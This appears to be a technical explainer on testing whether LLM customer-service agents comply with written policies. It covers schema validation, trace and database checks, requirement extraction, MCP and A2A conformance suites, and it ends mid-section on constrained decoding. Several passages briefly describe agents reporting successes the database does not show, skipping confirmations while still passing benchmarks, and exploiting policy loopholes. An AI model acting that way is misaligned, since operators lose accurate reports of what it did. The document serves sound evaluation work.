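# Verifying that an agent system complies with its specification: schema validation, execution testing and outcome audit

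## What it means for an agent system to comply with a specification

An agent system is a language model together with its instructions, its tools (the functions it may call) and the agent harness, which is the code that runs those functions. Besides writing text, it can act through software, for example by looking up a record, changing a booking or sending a payment. A specification is a written statement of what the system must, may and must not do. The system complies if it follows the specification in every run, but a tester has only a limited number of runs to judge from.

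Much of this is ordinary software testing, but language models complicate it. Their output varies, so the same request can lead to a different conversation each time. The specification is also usually written in plain prose, like a document for new employees, so no program can execute it directly.

### One run, from request to reply

An imaginary airline uses a customer-service agent. Before any customer arrives, the agent harness gives the model the airline's policy and a list of tools, each with a schema, a machine-readable description of the form that a call must take. A customer writes that she wants to cancel reservation K7P2 and gives her email address. The model cannot access the airline's database directly, so it outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, here `find_customer(email="a.ruiz@example.com")`. The harness runs the function and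 adds the tool result, a customer record, to the conversation that the model receives next. A second call, `get_reservation(reservation_id="K7P2")`, returns a flexible ticket with a $240 fare. The model tells the customer what it is about to do and asks whether to go ahead, and she says yes.

So far, nothing in the database has changed. The next call, `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="K7P2")`, is a write, which is a tool call that changes the database. It changes the reservation's status from active to cancelled. A second write, `issue_refund(reservation_id="K7P2", amount=240)`, adds a row to the refunds table. The model then tells the customer that the cancellation went through and that a $240 refund is on its way.

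The run leaves behind a trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. It also leaves a changed state, meaning the contents of the databases, files and accounts that the agent can change. A message in the trace can claim something that the state contradicts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked, when what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. If the refund call in the run above had failed, the model could still have written the same last sentence.

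Anthropic also notes that testing "an agent" always means testing the model and the harness together. This matters for compliance because the harness can break a rule that the model followed, for example by repeating a slow refund request without reporting it.

### Six rules for the airline's agent

The imaginary airline's specification has six rules:

- **R1.** Every tool call matches its schema.
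- **R2.** The agent identifies the customer before it opens a reservation.
- **R3.** The agent cancels a reservation only if the ticket is flexible or the customer booked it within the last 24 hours.
- **R4.** The agent gets the customer's explicit confirmation before any write.
- **R5.** After a cancellation the agent refunds the fare paid, exactly once.
- **R6.** After a tool error the agent retries at most twice and then hands over to a human, and it never reports a success that the database does not show.

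R3 and R4 closely resemble real test material. The airline policy in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, requires an explicit "yes" before the agent changes the booking database and allows any cancellation within 24 hours of booking. It also includes a warning that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. The tools do enforce a few restrictions, such as returning an error when a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. But `cancel_reservation` succeeds even on a ticket that the customer has no right to cancel. An agent that cancels such a ticket has executed a forbidden write, which is a write that the specification does not allow.

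*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), represents the agent's actions as a sequence π = (a₁, …, aₙ), pairs each action with the state just before it, and calls the rule a property φ. A run keeps the rule if the sequence satisfies the property, written π ⊨ φ, and verification checks whether it does. For R2, φ is the condition that no action opens a reservation unless an earlier action identified the customer. The run above satisfies it, since `find_customer` is a₁ and `get_reservation` is a₂. If the two calls were swapped, the run would break R2, although the database at the end would be the same. The last part of R6 cannot be checked from the sequence of actions alone, because it compares a sentence in the agent's reply with the contents of the database.

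### Verification and validation

A system can satisfy every rule in its specification and still serve its customers badly, so software engineers distinguish verification from validation. In verification they ask "Am I building the product right?" and in validation "Am I building the right product?" Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* credits these questions to the computer scientist Barry Boehm. NASA's *IV&V Overview* defines verification as determining whether the software fulfils its established requirements, and validation as determining whether it meets the needs of the mission and the customer.

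R3 shows the difference. Suppose the airline cancels a flight, and a passenger who bought an inflexible ticket a month ago asks to cancel her reservation. An agent that refuses has complied with R3. Most people would say the rule is wrong, and the policy in *τ-bench* does contain an exception for flights the airline cancelled. Testing against R3 cannot reveal the omission, because every such test uses R3 as its standard.

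The two questions are harder to separate when an agent does something nobody foresaw. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking task in a later version of the benchmark by finding a loophole in the policy. The run failed the test as written, yet Anthropic considers the solution better for the user. The airline might well disagree, since companies tend to close loopholes they learn about. Somebody with authority over the policy has to decide whether the agent, the policy or the test needs changing, because the test result alone does not settle this.

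### The test oracle

Verification needs a way to decide whether a run passed, which software testers call a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Formally, it is a partial function that maps a record of what the tester did and observed to true or false, so it may be undefined for some records.

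Barr and colleagues judge an oracle against a hypothetical ground truth G that always gives the right answer. An oracle D is sound if, for every run a, D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that every run it accepts is correct. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts every correct run. An unsound oracle produces false passes, where it accepts runs that broke a requirement, and an incomplete one produces false fails, where it rejects correct runs. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, an oracle that rejects every run is sound but useless. Achieving both is generally impossible, and nobody knows G except in trivial cases.

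*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, explains the difficulty with a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. There the right answers are known and the oracle is easy. For most real programs they are not known in advance, and working them out by hand costs a lot. Testers have partial answers to this, and they carry over to the airline:

- An assertion states a condition that the output must meet. For example, no reservation may have more than one refund.
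- A metamorphic relation compares related runs. Two customers with identical tickets who phrase the same request differently should end up with the same changes in the database.
- Differential testing runs two systems that ought to agree, say the old and the new version of the agent, and treats any disagreement as a possible bug.

Benchmarks instead fix the right answer beforehand. In the τ-bench family, a second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent gets a policy document and can reach the database only through a set of tools. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that the policy allows only one final database state. When the conversation ends, the scoring code compares the actual database with the expected one and searches the agent's replies for the information the customer needed; a run passes only if both are right. The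 2024 version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, for instance to switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone. They also added a generator that assembles tasks from small parts, and further pass criteria such as assertions about the final state and a search of the trace for required actions. Sierra, the company behind the family, released the third version in March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, it adds live voice calls, a banking domain with a knowledge base of 698 documents, and corrections to the older tasks, some of which had listed wrong expected actions. Airline scores before and after those corrections are therefore not strictly comparable.

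Passing such a task does not prove that the agent complied. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which violates their policy but leaves the final database exactly as expected. This is a near miss, a run that reaches the right final state although the agent skipped a required step. In Barr's terms, comparing final databases is an unsound oracle for R4.

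For a deployed airline service, usually nobody has written down what the database should contain after each conversation, because that depends on what the customers want and which tickets they hold. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes the common substitute as an LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and returns pass or fail. Human evaluation may still be more common than that description suggests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on a survey of 86 practitioners and 20 case studies, found that 74% of production agents depended primarily on it. Human readers and LLM judges can both give a verdict without an expected answer, but a smooth conversation can mislead them, and Im reports a forbidden cancellation that a judge passed.

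### Which check can see which breach

Deployed agents can finish their tasks and still violate policy without anyone noticing. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an agent system was tested in production at MontyCloud, a company that automates cloud operations, existing assessments missed policy violations that appeared only while the agents ran. This is one company's experience, but the problem is general because a check can find only violations that show up in the data it reads.

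Schema validation examines one tool call at a time, while trace checks examine the whole sequence of events. A state check compares the database after the run with either its initial state or an expected final state. In fault injection, the tester deliberately makes tools fail and uses the other checks to assess how the agent responds, since fault injection does not itself determine whether the agent complied.

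| Rule | Schema validation | Checks on the trace | Comparison of states | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: calls match their schema | Yes | Yes, by validating the recorded calls | No | Not needed |
| R2: identify the customer first | No | Yes | No, since reading changes nothing | Not needed |
| R3: cancel only eligible tickets | No | Yes, if the trace holds the ticket type and booking time | Yes | Not needed |
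| R4: confirmation before any write | No | Yes, once it is clear what counts as a "yes" | No | Not needed |
| R5: refund the fare exactly once | Only a missing or malformed amount | Often, but not a refund that the trace fails to show | Yes | Brings out double refunds |
| R6: retries, handover, honest report | No | Retries and handover | False reports of success, if read beside the reply | Needed, because few ordinary runs contain an error |

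Several of these checks do not need an expected answer for the whole conversation, so they can be used in a live service. For R3, the database holds the ticket type and booking time before the run and shows afterwards whether the reservation still stands, so a short program can do the check. A program can only partly check R4. If the customer replies "ok, and how long will the refund take?", a program can establish that a message came before the write, but a person or an LLM judge has to read the message to decide whether it was a confirmation.

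Combining the checks matters most for R5. Suppose the payment system issues the 240-dollar refund but its response is lost, so the agent harness records a timeout. The model calls `issue_refund` again, and this time the response arrives. Both calls match the schema, and the trace shows one failed refund and one successful refund, so the run looks correct. But the database contains two refunds, and the airline has lost an extra 240 dollars. A test can catch this error only if it includes timeouts and checks the database as well as the trace. R6 allows two retries after an error, so it permits the retry that breaks R5. The airline has to settle in its specification whether the agent must check the database before it retries a payment.

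## Turning a written policy into requirements that can be checked

The conflict between R5 and R6 over a refund that timed out becomes visible only when somebody reads the two rules side by side. A tester has to read the whole policy this way before writing any tests. The work has five steps:

1. Split the text into statements that a run can keep or break separately.
2. Number each statement, and keep the number when the wording changes, so that results from different months stay comparable.
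3. Mark each statement as mandatory, recommended or merely permitted.
4. Write down what evidence would show a breach, and whether it is in the trace or the database.
5. Assign a check, or record why there is none.

### R3 and R4, statement by statement

R3 contains two permissions and a prohibition. The agent may cancel a ticket if it is flexible, and it may cancel any ticket that the customer booked within the last 24 hours. It must not cancel an inflexible ticket booked earlier than that. A test of the prohibition therefore needs a ticket that is both inflexible and more than 24 hours old. If the test customer booked her inflexible ticket an hour ago, the agent may still cancel it.

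*AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates this step by deriving tests from an agent's business rules. The airline policy in τ²-bench has four grounds for cancellation, and the tool produced one permitted case for each. It also produced two prohibited cases in which the three grounds unrelated to insurance are absent. In one, the customer has no insurance, and in the other, her insurance does not cover her reason for cancelling.

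An agent cannot violate a permission, so an agent that refuses every cancellation never violates R3. If the airline wants eligible customers to get their cancellations, it needs a further requirement that the agent grant them.

R4 splits into a part that a program can check and a part that needs a reader.

| No. | Statement | Force | Evidence of a breach | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3.1 | The agent must not cancel an inflexible ticket booked more than 24 hours ago | Mandatory | Such a reservation changes from active to cancelled | Program that compares the database before and after the run |
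| R3.2 | The agent may cancel a flexible ticket, or any ticket booked within the last 24 hours | Permitted | None, since the agent may also refuse | None needed |
| R3.3 | Cancelling a flexible ticket after the flight has departed | Undecided | A cancellation later than the departure time | None until the airline decides |
| R4.1 | The customer replies to the agent's proposal before the write | Mandatory | No customer message between proposal and write | Program that reads the trace |
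| R4.2 | The reply explicitly confirms that write | Mandatory | A reply that only asks a question or concerns another booking | Person or LLM judge |
| R4.3 | One "yes" covers both the cancellation and the refund | Undecided | A refund without its own confirmation | None until the airline decides |

The policy text leaves R3.3 open. Suppose a customer with a flexible ticket asks to cancel the day after her flight left. R3 does not forbid the cancellation, and R5 then requires the agent to refund the full fare for a journey she may have taken. The airline almost certainly does not want to give that refund, but a tester who quietly adds "before departure" to the check would be testing a rule that nobody gave the agent. It is better to record the case as open, name the person who can decide it, and wait for the airline to amend the text.

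R4.3 comes from the run in the first section, where the customer said yes once and the agent then executed two writes. R3.1 also has a smaller gap. If a customer asks to cancel five minutes before the 24 hours are up and the agent cancels ten minutes later, the verdict depends on whether the time of the request or the time of the cancellation counts.

### The traceability file in SEP-2484

Testers can easily skip the last step, but one large software project, the Model Context Protocol, has made it compulsory. The protocol is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data, and changes to it start as numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). SEP-2484, created in March 2026 and listed as final in the protocol's index, sets a condition for later proposals that change the protocol's observable behaviour. According to the protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, such a proposal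 cannot become final until it has a test scenario, a reference implementation that passes it, and a traceability file.

The file, named `sep-NNNN.yaml` after the proposal's number, has a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal's specification. Each row points to a check or a documented exclusion. Under SEP-2484, the Model Context Protocol project accepts two reasons for an exclusion. Either the test framework cannot yet express the check, in which case the row should link to an open issue, or the requirement concerns something that protocol traffic does not show, such as how a program displays a result. A breach of a SHOULD produces a warning instead of a failure, and a MAY needs no row.

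The proposal's sponsor, who steers it through review, confirms that the file is complete but does not review the test code. SEP-2484 treats many exclusions as a reason to look closer. If a proposal has ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, either it is hard to test or whoever wrote the tests stopped early. The finished scenarios become part of a conformance suite that any developer can run. If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes precedence and the mismatch is treated as a bug in the test.

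The airline's table serves the same purpose. R3.2 is a MAY and could be left out, while R3.3 and R4.3 are exclusions with an open issue. But the airline has a harder task at the start than the protocol's developers, because a policy for customer-service staff rarely marks its obligations in capital letters.

### Extracting requirements by machine

A long policy can contain hundreds of statements, so several groups use language models to list the requirements. They differ over whether the model may add rules that the text only implies. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a Microsoft Research tool in which a model extracts only rules stated in the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. LLM judges then compare traces with those rules. For one τ²-bench airline run, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps.

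Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench traces from three models. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that received full marks from the benchmark, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. By far the most common violation, found in 128 of the 140 Claude traces, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but most customers would never notice. Sharma and colleagues therefore suggest that policies should separate mandatory constraints from optional guidance.

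In a hand check of ten extracted rules, nine were fully supported by the instructions and one had lost a condition. Of ten passages taken from the instructions, nine appeared in the extracted rules. Samples of ten are too small for a reliable error rate. The model also sometimes put the same instruction into two lists, so the agent lost points twice for one mistake. Giving each requirement a single number would prevent this.

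AgenTest lets the model infer rules from the instructions, the tool definitions and its general knowledge of the business. Across three τ²-bench domains, Quan and colleagues obtained 483 candidate rules. The tool then removed duplicates and inapplicable rules and added some it had missed, which left 369. Splitting these into separate cases gave 551 specifications in Given–When–Then form. In this form, R3.1 would be "Given an inflexible ticket booked a month ago, when the customer asks to cancel it, then the agent must not cancel."

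Two of the paper's authors judged every specification, and 88.0% were correct. All those from tool definitions were correct, compared with 91.2% from the instructions and 80.6% from general knowledge. The 66 wrong ones fall into three groups:

- 30 had no support in their source, such as a rule against post-office-box addresses.
- 19 contradicted the instructions or the tool documentation.
- 17 had lost a condition, for example by allowing compensation for a gold member who had not complained.

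Adding a prohibition that isn't in the policy leads to false fails, because a compliant agent breaks it. Leaving out a condition on a permission can lead to false passes, because an agent that ignores the condition still meets the written requirement.

Inferring unwritten rules is still worthwhile, because policies leave out things that everyone takes for granted. In an example from Quan and colleagues, Alice asks an airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the agent does so and charges Bob's card. The imaginary airline's six rules have the same gap. R2 requires the agent to identify the customer, but no rule requires the reservation to be that customer's, so the agent could identify Alice, get her confirmation and cancel Bob's flexible ticket without breaking any rule. When Quan and colleagues tested agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 of the 89 rules that the agents broke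 appeared in neither the instructions nor the tool definitions. They count these cases as defects of the agent as a whole. If compliance means following the written specification, the defect is in the specification, and an inferred rule becomes a requirement only when the airline adopts it.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch extraction errors mostly without human readers. It uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that takes a logical formula about numbers, true-or-false facts and similar objects, and looks for values that make it true. For example, the solver can return x = 6 for "x is a whole number, x > 5 and x < 8", and it proves that "x > 5 and x < 3" has no solution.

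MANTRA has a language model describe the same part of a manual twice, independently. One description is a set of checks C on the trace, such as "no purchase order if the item is in stock". The other is a world model W, which defines when each tool call is permitted and what it changes. A solver then searches all traces up to a fixed length for two kinds of disagreement: a trace that passes every check in C but is forbidden under W, and a trace that is permitted under W but breaks a single check in C.

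In the airline example, suppose the model wrote the check "never cancel an inflexible ticket" and left out the 24-hour condition, which the world model included. The solver would find a run in which the agent cancels an inflexible ticket one hour after booking. The world model permits that run but the check rejects it, so one of the two must be wrong. A repair loop then revises them, and a person steps in only if the loop fails. Anand and colleagues used this method to build 285 tasks in six domains, some from manuals of more than 50 pages.

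The two descriptions can agree and still be wrong. If the model misreads a sentence the same way twice, the solver finds no disagreement. Quan and colleagues ran MANTRA's published tests on the τ²-bench agents, and their manual review confirmed only 16 of 281 reported failures. This is a poor result, but it does not measure how many extracted rules were wrong. MANTRA's test harness has no simulated customer and tells the agent not to ask for confirmation, and the reviewers did not count failures caused by this setup as confirmed. Quan and colleagues were also comparing MANTRA with their own tool.

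Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, a post of June 2026, presents the company's open-source framework ASSERT as a way to convert written behaviour requirements into executable tests. According to the ASSERT documentation, a model drafts a taxonomy of permissible and impermissible behaviours. The framework relies on people to correct these extracted rules, and developers and policy experts can edit the taxonomy before tests are generated. Because the taxonomy includes permissible behaviour, the tests can also catch an agent that refuses everything.

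Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* demonstrates this on a bank's support agent. The requirement, which named no product, was that nobody may read or change a sensitive customer's data without verified authorization. ASSERT generated cases for deposits, loans, brokerage and client records, which showed that the existing authorization check worked but covered only deposits. The agent broke the requirement on 8% of 72 test prompts, and on none after Microsoft applied one coded rule to every service. The post does not report how often the drafted taxonomy was wrong, so ASSERT's extraction cannot be compared with AgenTest's.

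### When the policy allows two answers

Any list of requirements, whoever writes it, will contain arbitrary choices if the text has more than one reasonable meaning. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench clause by clause and found 17 points where a competent agent could justify more than one action. Cao sorts these loopholes into five types, most of which also occur in the imaginary airline's rules:

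- **Scope gap.** The policy does not mention the situation at all. The τ²-bench airline forbids changes to basic economy flights, but its policy is silent on cancelling and rebooking to get the same effect.
- **Silence on an edge case.** A clause covers the topic but omits a boundary, as R3 does with departed flights.
- **Conflicting clauses.** Two clear rules point in different directions, like R5 and R6 after a timeout.
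- **Implicit precondition.** A rule depends on an undefined concept. R2 does not define what identifies a customer, and an email address may not be enough.
- **Compositional ambiguity.** The policy does not settle whether the agent may apply two rules in sequence, for instance by upgrading a basic economy ticket and then changing the flight.

Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such loopholes, and the benchmark scored only one reading as correct. In one task, the policy provides for compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the reservation. The agents treated the change as a precondition and withheld the compensation, but the expected answer granted it, so all 12 runs (four by each of three models) failed.

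The average success rate was 37% on the seven tasks and 51% on the other 43. The gap was largest for GPT-5, which scored 32.1% on the seven tasks and 64.5% on the others. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's success rate should have dropped the least. This is plausible but not conclusive, since each model had only 28 runs on those tasks. For the other two models, the gap was about five percentage points, equivalent to one or two of the 28 runs. In the retail domain, Cao found two ambiguities but no affected tasks, because the tools rejected the disputed actions.

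By Cao's count, Sierra's corrections in τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. They altered the simulated customer's instructions or the expected actions, but not the policy. Keeping the policy fixed makes the untouched tasks comparable with earlier versions. Cao objects that the ambiguous clauses remain and that repairs to individual tasks can contradict each other. For example, two of the revised tasks depend on the same clause about upgrading and then changing a flight, but the correct action is now to allow this workaround in one task and refuse it in the other. A clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both.

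Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, also want to correct the agent's understanding of the policy, but they treat the benchmark's expected answers as the airline's true requirements. They clarify the compensation clause to say that payment does not depend on whether the customer wants to change the flight. Treating expected answers as requirements works for their experiment, in which an agent learns from a developer's feedback, but it is risky as a general practice. For example, the benchmark's policy limits insurance refunds to health or weather reasons, but one expected answer grants a refund for another reason. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such a mismatch would normally count as an annotation error, and adopting it as policy would cost the airline money because of one annotator's mistake.

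Repairing the task may be enough for a benchmark, but it is not enough for a deployed agent, because no test author controls what real customers ask. The airline should therefore amend R3 or make `cancel_reservation` reject departed flights, and then update the tests to match.

### Requirements that no test exercises

A run in which nobody asks to cancel anything satisfies R3.1 automatically, so a hundred test conversations about seat changes would all pass without testing it. The tester should therefore count only the runs in which the agent had an opportunity to break the requirement.

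Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured how many policy items a test set exercises in this sense. For a policy with N items, let T(pₖ) be the set of tasks in which the customer's request conflicts with item pₖ. Coverage is then the share of items with at least K such tasks:

coverage = |{k : |T(pₖ)| ≥ K}| / N

With K = 3, a policy item counts as covered only if at least three tasks conflict with it. The 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench reached a coverage of 0.31 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the conflicts and 0.46 when GPT-5.4 did, so more than half of the items were uncovered by either count. The large difference between the judges suggests that both figures are rough. Uncovered items may still have been tested, because they can have one or two conflicting tasks and the measure ignores tasks in which the request is permitted.

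Some requirements cannot be tested in the available environment. Quan and colleagues could not set up a test for 47 of their 551 specifications. In 26 cases the specification was wrong, and in the other 21 the environment could not represent the situation required for the test, such as a phone line the customer had moved to another provider.

The traceability table needs to mark each requirement as "passed", "failed" or, if no test covered it, "unknown". If no test customer asks to cancel an old inflexible ticket, the entry for R3.1 is "unknown", even if the agent passed every test the airline ran.

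## Validating messages and tool calls against a schema

R1, which requires every tool call to match its schema, is the easiest of the airline's rules to test. Any run with a tool call tests it, and a program called a validator can check the call against its schema without a person or an LLM judge. Agents usually send tool calls as JSON, a text format for named fields, lists, strings and numbers. Developers usually write the schemas in JSON Schema, a language for describing which JSON is acceptable.

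### How a validator decides

Suppose the airline gives `cancel_reservation` three optional arguments besides the reservation number:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reservation_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9]{4}$"},
    "reason": {"enum": ["customer_request", "schedule_change", "other"]},
    "note": {"type": "string"},
    "receipt_email": {"type": "string", "format": "email"}
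  },
  "required": ["reservation_id"],
  "if": {
    "properties": {"reason": {"const": "other"}},
    "required": ["reason"]
  },
  "then": {"required": ["note"]}
}
```

The validator accepts the arguments only if they pass every test that applies to them:

- `type` fixes the kind of value, here an object (a set of named fields) or a string.
- `properties` gives each named field a schema of its own, which the validator applies only if the field is present.
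- `required` lists the fields that must be present.
- `enum` lists the permitted values, and `const` permits a single one.
- `pattern` is a regular expression that a string must match, here exactly four capital letters or digits.
- `if` and `then` add a condition. If the reason is "other", the call must include a note.

| Arguments | Verdict | Deciding keyword |
|---|---|---|
| `{"reservation_id": "K7P2"}` | Valid | All tests passed |
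| `{}` | Invalid | `required` |
| `{"reservation_id": 4711}` | Invalid | `type` |
| `{"reservation_id": "k7p2"}` | Invalid | `pattern` |
| `{"reservation_id": "K7P2", "reason": "refund"}` | Invalid | `enum` |
| `{"reservation_id": "K7P2", "reason": "other"}` | Invalid | `then` |
| `{"reservation_id": "K7P2", "dry_run": true}` | Valid | None, since the schema does not mention unknown fields |
| `{"reservation_id": "K7P2", "receipt_email": "none"}` | Depends on the validator's settings | `format` |

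Schemas are easy to get slightly wrong. The `pattern` keyword tests only strings, so without `"type": "string"` the number 4711 would pass. Without `^` and `$`, the pattern would accept any string that contains four such characters in a row, such as "K7P2-OLD". The `if` needs its own `required` because `properties` ignores missing fields. Without it, a call with no reason would meet the condition, and the validator would reject the plain call in the first row for lacking a note.

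The last two rows of the table follow from defaults in Draft 2020-12 of the JSON Schema standard. By default, a validator accepts unknown fields unless the schema forbids them. A model might add `dry_run` because other tools offer a rehearsal mode. If the function ignores the extra field, the airline cancels the reservation while the model tells the customer that this was only a trial. Adding `"additionalProperties": false` makes the validator reject the call. It also makes the validator reject fields named only in another part of the schema, so a schema assembled from several parts needs `unevaluatedProperties` instead.

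The draft also treats `format` as an annotation by default, so the validator records the expected format without checking values against it. Users can turn this check on, as Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) did for the Python validator they used in *JSONSchemaBench*. Two validators that follow the standard can therefore give different results for the malformed email address. The airline should set this option explicitly and include a malformed address in its tests.

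### Where to validate

Validation can start with the tool declarations, before the agent runs. JSON Schema includes a schema for checking other schemas, but it catches only some mistakes. Draft 2020-12 allows keywords it does not define, so misspelling `required` as `requierd` raises no error, and the keyword has no effect. A safer approach is to keep a set of calls that should fail, like the invalid rows of the table, and test them whenever the schema changes. These tests cannot show whether the function behaves as described.

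The agent harness should validate each call's arguments before it runs the function. If they are invalid, it can return the validator's error message so the model can correct the call. The harness should still record the rejected call, because the call broke R1 even though the database is unchanged. The airline has to decide whether a rejected call counts as a tool error under R6 and uses up one of the two retries.

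Tool results can be malformed too. If `get_reservation` returns a record without a booking time, the model cannot apply the 24-hour condition in R3 and may guess. Validating the result turns the missing field into an error that the agent has to handle. Validation is also useful for final output that another program reads, such as a form that hands the conversation over to a human.

A schema validator checks each message separately, so it does not detect valid messages that arrive in the wrong order. Protocols need separate rules for this. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for delegating tasks between agents, for example when a travel agency's agent asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), describes a defined set of states for each task. Once a task reaches a final state (completed, failed, cancelled or rejected), any further message to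 it produces an `UnsupportedOperationError`. An agent must also announce a task before sending updates about it. Servers running version 0.3 tolerated some departures from this order, but under version 1.0 these departures raise an `InvalidAgentResponseError`. Ghumare warns that this error appears only when the agent runs, so a developer who only loads the new library will not notice the problem.

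### Conformance suites

A conformance suite is a shared set of tests for whether an implementation follows a protocol. The Model Context Protocol project uses its own suite, which includes the scenarios required by SEP-2484, to grade its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries with which developers build clients and servers. Each official SDK runs the suite on its current code and publishes the results. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* defines three grades:

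| Tier | Share of tests passed | Moved down after four weeks in which |
|---|---|---|
| 1, fully supported | 100% | any test fails |
| 2, working towards full support | 80% | more than 20% of tests fail |
| 3, experimental or specialized | No minimum | Not applicable |

The pass rate counts only the required tests that apply to the SDK. It leaves out tests for experimental features, tests marked as pending or skipped, and tests whose correctness somebody has disputed. If a suite had 100 tests and these exclusions removed 15, an SDK that passed the other 85 would score 100%. Excluding a disputed test is fair to the SDK's maintainers, but it makes the pass rate hard to interpret without the list of exclusions. The rate also gives every test the same weight, so a Tier 2 SDK can fail an important test and stay in Tier 2.

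The official *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, published by a2aproject, the group that maintains the protocol, instead chooses capability tests according to the agent card, a JSON file in which the publisher lists the agent's skills, network addresses and supported optional features. For example, an agent whose card declares streaming has to pass the streaming tests. The kit separates mandatory from optional requirements, and its instructions give each requirement an identifier, a section of the specification, a level (MUST, SHOULD or MAY) and an expected behaviour, much like the airline's own table.

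Even if tests are chosen by what an agent declares, the agent can't avoid them all by declaring nothing. According to Ghumare, if an agent's card does not declare push notifications, the agent must respond to requests for them with a `PushNotificationNotSupportedError`, which a tester can also check.

Two implementations can both conform to a specification and still fail to work together, because they may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently. The integration test kit *ITK* (a2aproject, 2026) therefore tests different A2A SDKs and versions against each other. Two SDKs can also communicate successfully without conforming, if they misread the specification in the same way.

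All these suites test how software handles the protocol. If the airline builds its tool server on a Tier 1 SDK, it gets well-tested message handling, but the suite doesn't cover `cancel_reservation` or its schema.

### Do deployed A2A agents conform?

In the description of *a2a-compliance*, a testing tool for people who operate A2A agents, UltraSkye (2026) states that real-world compliance is "near zero". UltraSkye attributes this claim to the protocol's maintainers and links to an issue in their repository, but does not say how many endpoints were tested or which tests they failed. UltraSkye also uses the claim to argue for using the tool.

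Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, gives counts, though only for agent cards. Lane requested a card from 22,341 web hosts, drawn from a catalogue of companies that offer APIs, at both the current and the older standard address. Of these hosts, 20,185 answered, but only 65 providers served a card. Ten cards passed every structural check, 14 had minor faults and 41 failed. Fifteen of the 65 were at the older address, where a client that follows the current version would not look.

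The split between passes and failures is doubtful, because Lane says the checks follow version 1.0 but some of them match version 0.3. Lane faults cards for using `supportedInterfaces`, and counts 40 cards without a `protocolVersion` and eight without a `url`. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 replaced the card's single `url` with `supportedInterfaces`, a list whose entries each have a `url` and `protocolVersion`. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference also lists `supportedInterfaces` as required. Some of the 41 failures may therefore be correct 1.0 cards.

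Some of the ten passes may also be wrong. One of the cards that passed, from the software company Pydantic, uses the field `preferredTransport`. Quarkus, a Java project that released an early A2A library for version 1.0, tells developers to replace that field with `supportedInterfaces`. Other faults do not depend on these changes. For example, 12 cards have skills that are not a list.

A correct agent card would not show that the agent behind it supports A2A. Pydantic's card points to a server for the Model Context Protocol, and Lane found others like it. Lane's survey is evidence that few companies publish agent cards and that many of those cards have faults. The share of A2A endpoints that comply with the protocol is unknown because Lane did not send them any tasks.

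### Constrained decoding

Instead of rejecting a malformed call after the model has written it, developers can prevent the model from writing one. A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, a separate program works out which tokens could still lead to valid output and blocks the rest. Geng and colleagues write the step as

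v′ = m ⊙ v

where v is the model's output for all tokens, m is a mask with 1 for each permitted token and 0 for each blocked one, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The software picks a token from the remaining ones, appends it to the output and computes a new mask.

Suppose the model has written `{"reservation_id": "K7P`. The pattern requires exactly one more capital letter or digit. The mask allows the token `2`, and also `2"` if the vocabulary contains it, but blocks `p` and `22`. It also blocks a closing quotation mark on its own until the fourth character is in place.

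This works only as far as the software supports the schema's keywords. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real projects and tested six implementations: Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp, XGrammar and the services of OpenAI and Gemini. They used three measures:

- **Declared coverage** is the share of schemas that the software processes without rejecting them or crashing.
- **Empirical coverage** is the share for which the output in the experiment was valid.
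- **Compliance rate** is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage.

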